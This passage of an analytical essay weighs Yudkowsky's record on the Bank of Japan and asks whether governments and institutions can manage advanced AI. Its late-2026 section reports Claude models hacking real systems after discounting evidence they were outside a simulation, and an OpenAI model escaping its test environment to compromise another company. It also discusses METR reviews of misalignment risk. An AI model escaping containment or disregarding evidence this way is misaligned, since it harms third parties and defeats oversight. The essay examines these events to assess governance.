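A hypothetical example shows why he needs both. Suppose an outsider spots 80% of an institution's bad policies but also condemns 20% of its good ones. If 10 of its 100 policies are bad, the outsider condemns 8 bad policies and 18 good ones, and is right less than a third of the time. If 50 are bad, the outsider condemns 40 bad policies and 10 good ones, and is right 80% of the time. Studying an institution's incentives can help with estimating how many of its policies are likely to be bad, but it helps much less with estimating how often the outsider raises false alarms. The outsider needs a record of past judgements, including the failures, to estimate that.

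### Testing the method on the Bank of Japan

The book's lead example looks like part of such a record. Before 2013 Yudkowsky had called Japan's monetary policy deranged, relying on economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner. A friend he calls "John" asked how he could know, since Japan's slump might have other causes, such as a shrinking and ageing population. Less than a month after this exchange, the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that inflation-adjusted economic growth was 2.3% "immediately after", whereas the earlier trend had been downward. He believed the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

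He admitted that this test favoured him, because governments are most likely to try proposals that already have respectable support. Nobel laureates had criticised the bank, and earlier Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money. So even a complete success would have shown only that he could choose well between groups of experts, not that he could outdo all of them.

The success itself is doubtful. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) compared the story with official figures and found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but he could see no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, and no clear effect on unemployment. Inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target until at least 2022, except for a jump in 2014 that he attributed to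 a sales-tax rise. Barnett did not think that creating more money had been a mistake, and he did not strongly disagree with Sumner's general views.

Sumner thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He believed the new policy had temporarily raised real output, and pointed out that share prices had responded as if it would. Unemployment had also fallen well below its level in the boom of 2006. The number of working-age people was growing much more slowly, so steady growth was better than it looked. John had made a similar point about population for the other side. But Sumner said that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, and that creating money does not raise real output in the long run. Barnett roughly agreed and accepted that the policy might have done modest good.

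Other readers replied that Japan never fully tried the policy Yudkowsky favoured. Sumner's theory required money loose enough to raise inflation, and inflation barely rose, so the prediction of large gains was never tested. Barnett answered that if the old policy had cost trillions, even a partial correction should have had a noticeable effect.

The argument that Japan did too little may defend the policy, but it can't help Yudkowsky, who presented the episode as a test he had passed. If Japan never really tried the policy, the episode can't count in his favour, and if Japan partly tried it, the results support a much smaller claim. Alexander, a careful and sympathetic reader, also missed the error, and his review repeated that the economy had "instantly improved".

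The theory of incentives does not depend on this example. A central bank could still persist in a mistake that its governors had no reason to correct, and the slow spread of the infection checklist is better evidence that institutions fail to make obvious improvements. The episode does weaken the second claim, that an outsider can tell when to overrule the experts. Yudkowsky may have picked the right economist and still misjudged both the size of the problem and the result of the remedy, which he could have checked against public figures. Barnett counts the episode as one of the book's two main examples of Yudkowsky knowing better than experts, and the other, the light bulbs, involved only one patient.

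## Whether leaders and institutions can be trusted with AI

Yudkowsky believes that a serious mistake with advanced AI could kill everyone, which means far more depends on the people in charge of it than on those running a central bank. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether elites, chiefly leaders in government and business, would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without the special efforts that Yudkowsky wanted.

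### The 2013 argument for hope

Muehlhauser wrote out an argument that they would, and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. Muehlhauser did not endorse it, and said Shulman might not endorse the details. It has three steps:

- Visible signals will come before human-level AI. New ideas often take years of small improvements, and progress in areas such as speech, vision and games had mostly been smooth.
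- Elites who see the signals will take safety measures. They had done so for asteroids, and self-interest should push them harder on AI than on climate change.
- The measures will be enough. Leaders can find the best experts through simple signs such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help with safety research, and countries can overcome arms races.

Muehlhauser put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he expected their measures to be inadequate.

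The argument needs all three steps, so moderate doubts about them compound. If the first step has a 90% chance of holding, and each of the others has a 70% chance once the step before it has held, the argument has a 44% chance of holding. That doesn't make disaster 56% likely, because AI might turn out to be safe without much help from anyone.

### What past crises suggest

MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick to study how policymakers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* reports his early findings and lists the six features of AGI that he and Muehlhauser looked for in past cases. The table applies these features to two of those cases.

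| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| May become a threat at an unpredictable time | Similar, though crises recur | Different: the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience of it | Partly similar: worse than earlier crises, but not a new kind of event | Partly similar: some countries had already eliminated it |
| May need difficult global coordination | Fairly similar, but mostly within one country | Similar only in part |
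| May need long, careful preparation | Unclear | Countries had done most of the work before the campaign |
| Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Weaker: few people's lives were at risk | Countries could save money on vaccination |
| Could be a global disaster | Much smaller | About two million deaths a year by 1966 |

MIRI largely set aside the seemingly obvious comparison with climate change. Its worst effects would fall on poor people in poor countries rather than on policymakers, and scientists considered human extinction from it very unlikely. A weak response to climate change might therefore be poor evidence of how leaders would treat a threat to their own lives.

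That reasoning works only if leaders believe that AI threatens their lives. Sinick pointed out that someone who thinks the risk is large may act because nobody else will, while someone who thinks it is small can assume that dealing with it is somebody else's responsibility.

Sinick found the financial crisis more worrying. It cost Americans about $13 trillion and hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet those in power did not recognise the danger and work together to prevent it. Senior officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal with AI successfully. He relied mainly on one book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder, so his conclusion is tentative.

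Sinick examined his other cases in less depth, and they point in different directions. Governments may have acted surprisingly fast against chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But Sinick thought leaders made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, even though they had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. He thought their conduct counts against trusting elites with AI if the chance of such a war was even 1%.

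### What Yudkowsky would require of an AI project

Yudkowsky set a much higher standard than these cases did. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from November 2017, named six requirements:

- **Trustworthy command:** the people who control the project understand how dangerous it is.
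- **Research closure:** the project can keep its discoveries secret.
- **Operational security:** outsiders, including foreign spies, cannot steal the code.
- **Commitment to the common good:** the project cares about people now and about the long-term future.
- **Alignment mindset:** a technical leader can invent new ways to make an AGI safe and has the power to insist on them, and everyone expects the job to be very hard.
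- **Resources:** the project can stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.

He described several levels of performance on each. For security, the "token" level means strangers can't wander through the building. At the "improving" level, the project encrypts its files, and "your little brother" can't steal them. An "adequate" project screens its staff as governments do for secret work and keeps the code on guarded computers with no outside connection, so that even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal it.

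The "excellent" level is military-grade security, but Yudkowsky thought trying to get it would probably do harm. Only an organisation such as a government could provide it, and he did not trust governments to command the project or serve the common good.

Yudkowsky wanted tight security because he expected a project to have an AGI for at least a year before the project could safely use it to stop others. During that time, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and run it at full power.

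Yudkowsky thought no existing project came close to meeting all six requirements. He credited Google's AI lab DeepMind with "a great mass of superior people", but thought it lacked secrecy, security and a proper understanding of the danger.

The alignment mindset is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's standard. He argued that people with ordinary caution can't recognise the deeper kind in others, and wrote that getting it essentially meant trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, with a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano. If he is right, officials can't check who has this deeper caution and must take his word for it. Defenders of modesty had a similar objection to his confidence about Japan, though in that case there were at least public data to check.

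In a written discussion in September 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was pessimistic mainly for technical or social reasons. He answered that the difficulties were technical. He thought that even if a few leading projects cooperated, they could not make a powerful AGI safe in the three months to two years it might take somebody else to build a dangerous one.

Another participant said this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could simply agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no remotely plausible amount of coordination would achieve that. He also doubted that public fear would help, because a delay was no use if everyone died at the end of it. He considered governments "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. On this view, the last step of the 2013 argument fails no matter how able or well-meaning the leaders are.

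### Whether a warning shot would change anything

A warning shot is an AI incident that is alarming enough to alert governments and the public but is not a catastrophe. Soares argued in 2022 that such an incident probably would not change much, citing the response to COVID. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments had still not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them.

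He thought this should have been a far easier problem than AI. Few scientists do the work, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it, whereas AI companies stand to make enormous profits. In 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. By his account they had made a "valiant effort" and achieved almost nothing.

Readers replied that governments are large and uneven, and can fail at one task while managing a harder one. They mentioned Y2K computer repairs, asteroid tracking, and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found officials easy to influence. Another questioned whether anyone had seriously tried, since nobody had listed the failed campaigns.

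The strength of Soares's example depends on how often governments that would handle AI well would still fail on gain-of-function research. Suppose you start at even odds that governments would respond well to an AI warning shot, and think those that would respond badly have a 95% chance of failing on gain-of-function research. Seeing that failure lowers your estimate to 39% if the better governments would fail 60% of the time, and to just under 10% if they would fail only 10% of the time. Soares gave reasons to think the research was easy to ban, but one case can't establish the lower failure rate.

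Yudkowsky's defenders had a better answer to the list of government successes. They said AGI was harder than anything governments had managed before, so ordinary competence would not be enough. Many past bans also covered things that few people badly wanted. Chemical weapons had limited military value, and industry could replace chlorofluorocarbons. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a stronger example of success, but the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit it and could pressure smaller countries.

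Other readers pointed out that a warning shot might work without governments, by persuading AI companies to slow down or spend more on safety.

### How officials responded after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments soon paid far more attention to AI. An OpenAI employee later wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governments. He said that he and others had told them so beforehand, and that they should change their minds more than they had.

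One person who had shared the pessimism from about 2018 to 2021 largely accepted this. He had wrongly believed that people would find no development more alarming than business as usual. He decided to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when no clearly stated model supported it. But he still thought governments might do more harm than good, and that it was too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted.

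*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models and world leaders held a summit on AI safety. But later summits turned to investment and adoption, and the US government opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced AI. So the pessimists had underestimated how quickly officials would react, but their critics had less reason to expect the reaction to last.

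By 2025 Soares was more hopeful about officials. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalled a dinner at which the other guests spoke cautiously about AI helping Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he worried more about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) wiping people out, and that this could start within three years.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Before publishing the book, Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly and one gave qualified support. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

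This is good evidence that officials will listen but weak evidence that they will act. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that sympathetic officials can't solve the problem unless many more join them. These officials are in a similar position to the investors who privately thought the rule about red-haired founders was ridiculous but still followed it.

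Soares thought campaigners had made matters worse by hiding what they believed. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had wanted the bill's supporters to talk openly about extinction, because he thought nobody would believe AI was a deadly threat if the proposed answer was paperwork. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

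A critic also doubted that blunt talk had made officials more receptive, and attributed the change almost entirely to better AI. Soares replied that officials had been receptive since he began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, though ChatGPT had already been released by then.

Soares and Yudkowsky remained sceptical about warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a superintelligence would not act clumsily and give people time to recover. Any warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

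They repeated the point about gain-of-function research but conceded that a warning could help governments that had prepared for one. They cited the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the attacks as an opportunity. In the same way, politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a smaller AI disaster to do it.

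Yudkowsky's view of what governments could do changed a good deal between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 he saw little use in delay and ruled out a worldwide agreement not to build AGI, but by 2025 he and Soares were asking governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. He still did not expect anyone to solve the technical problem in time, so he saw stopping development as the main hope left.

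### The three steps in late 2026

AI systems have already shown warning signs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but it concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. According to The Framework (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

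Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in 2025 that people would shrug at such events, writing that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". But the OpenAI incident did make the news, and within days members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then began to take them seriously.

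The second step, in which elites take safety measures, has only partly happened. The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them.

The United States had no comparable law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three newer proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

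- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, and only one of its backers is a Republican.

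Under one agreement with the White House, American companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent evaluators. The White House has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, would get access similar to an employee's. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in telling the Senate that companies decide how far such promises go.

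Companies also have reasons to prefer weak rules. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. He thought the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The incidents caused alarm and led to many proposals, but not to an American law that would prevent another incident. Soares's prediction about governments has therefore been more accurate than his and Yudkowsky's prediction of indifference.

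The third step, that the measures will be enough, has the least support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through acting against people's intentions. The three METR reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. That protection will weaken as models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

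The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its next assessments, published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

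METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but have to trust its judgement on most of the evidence behind them.
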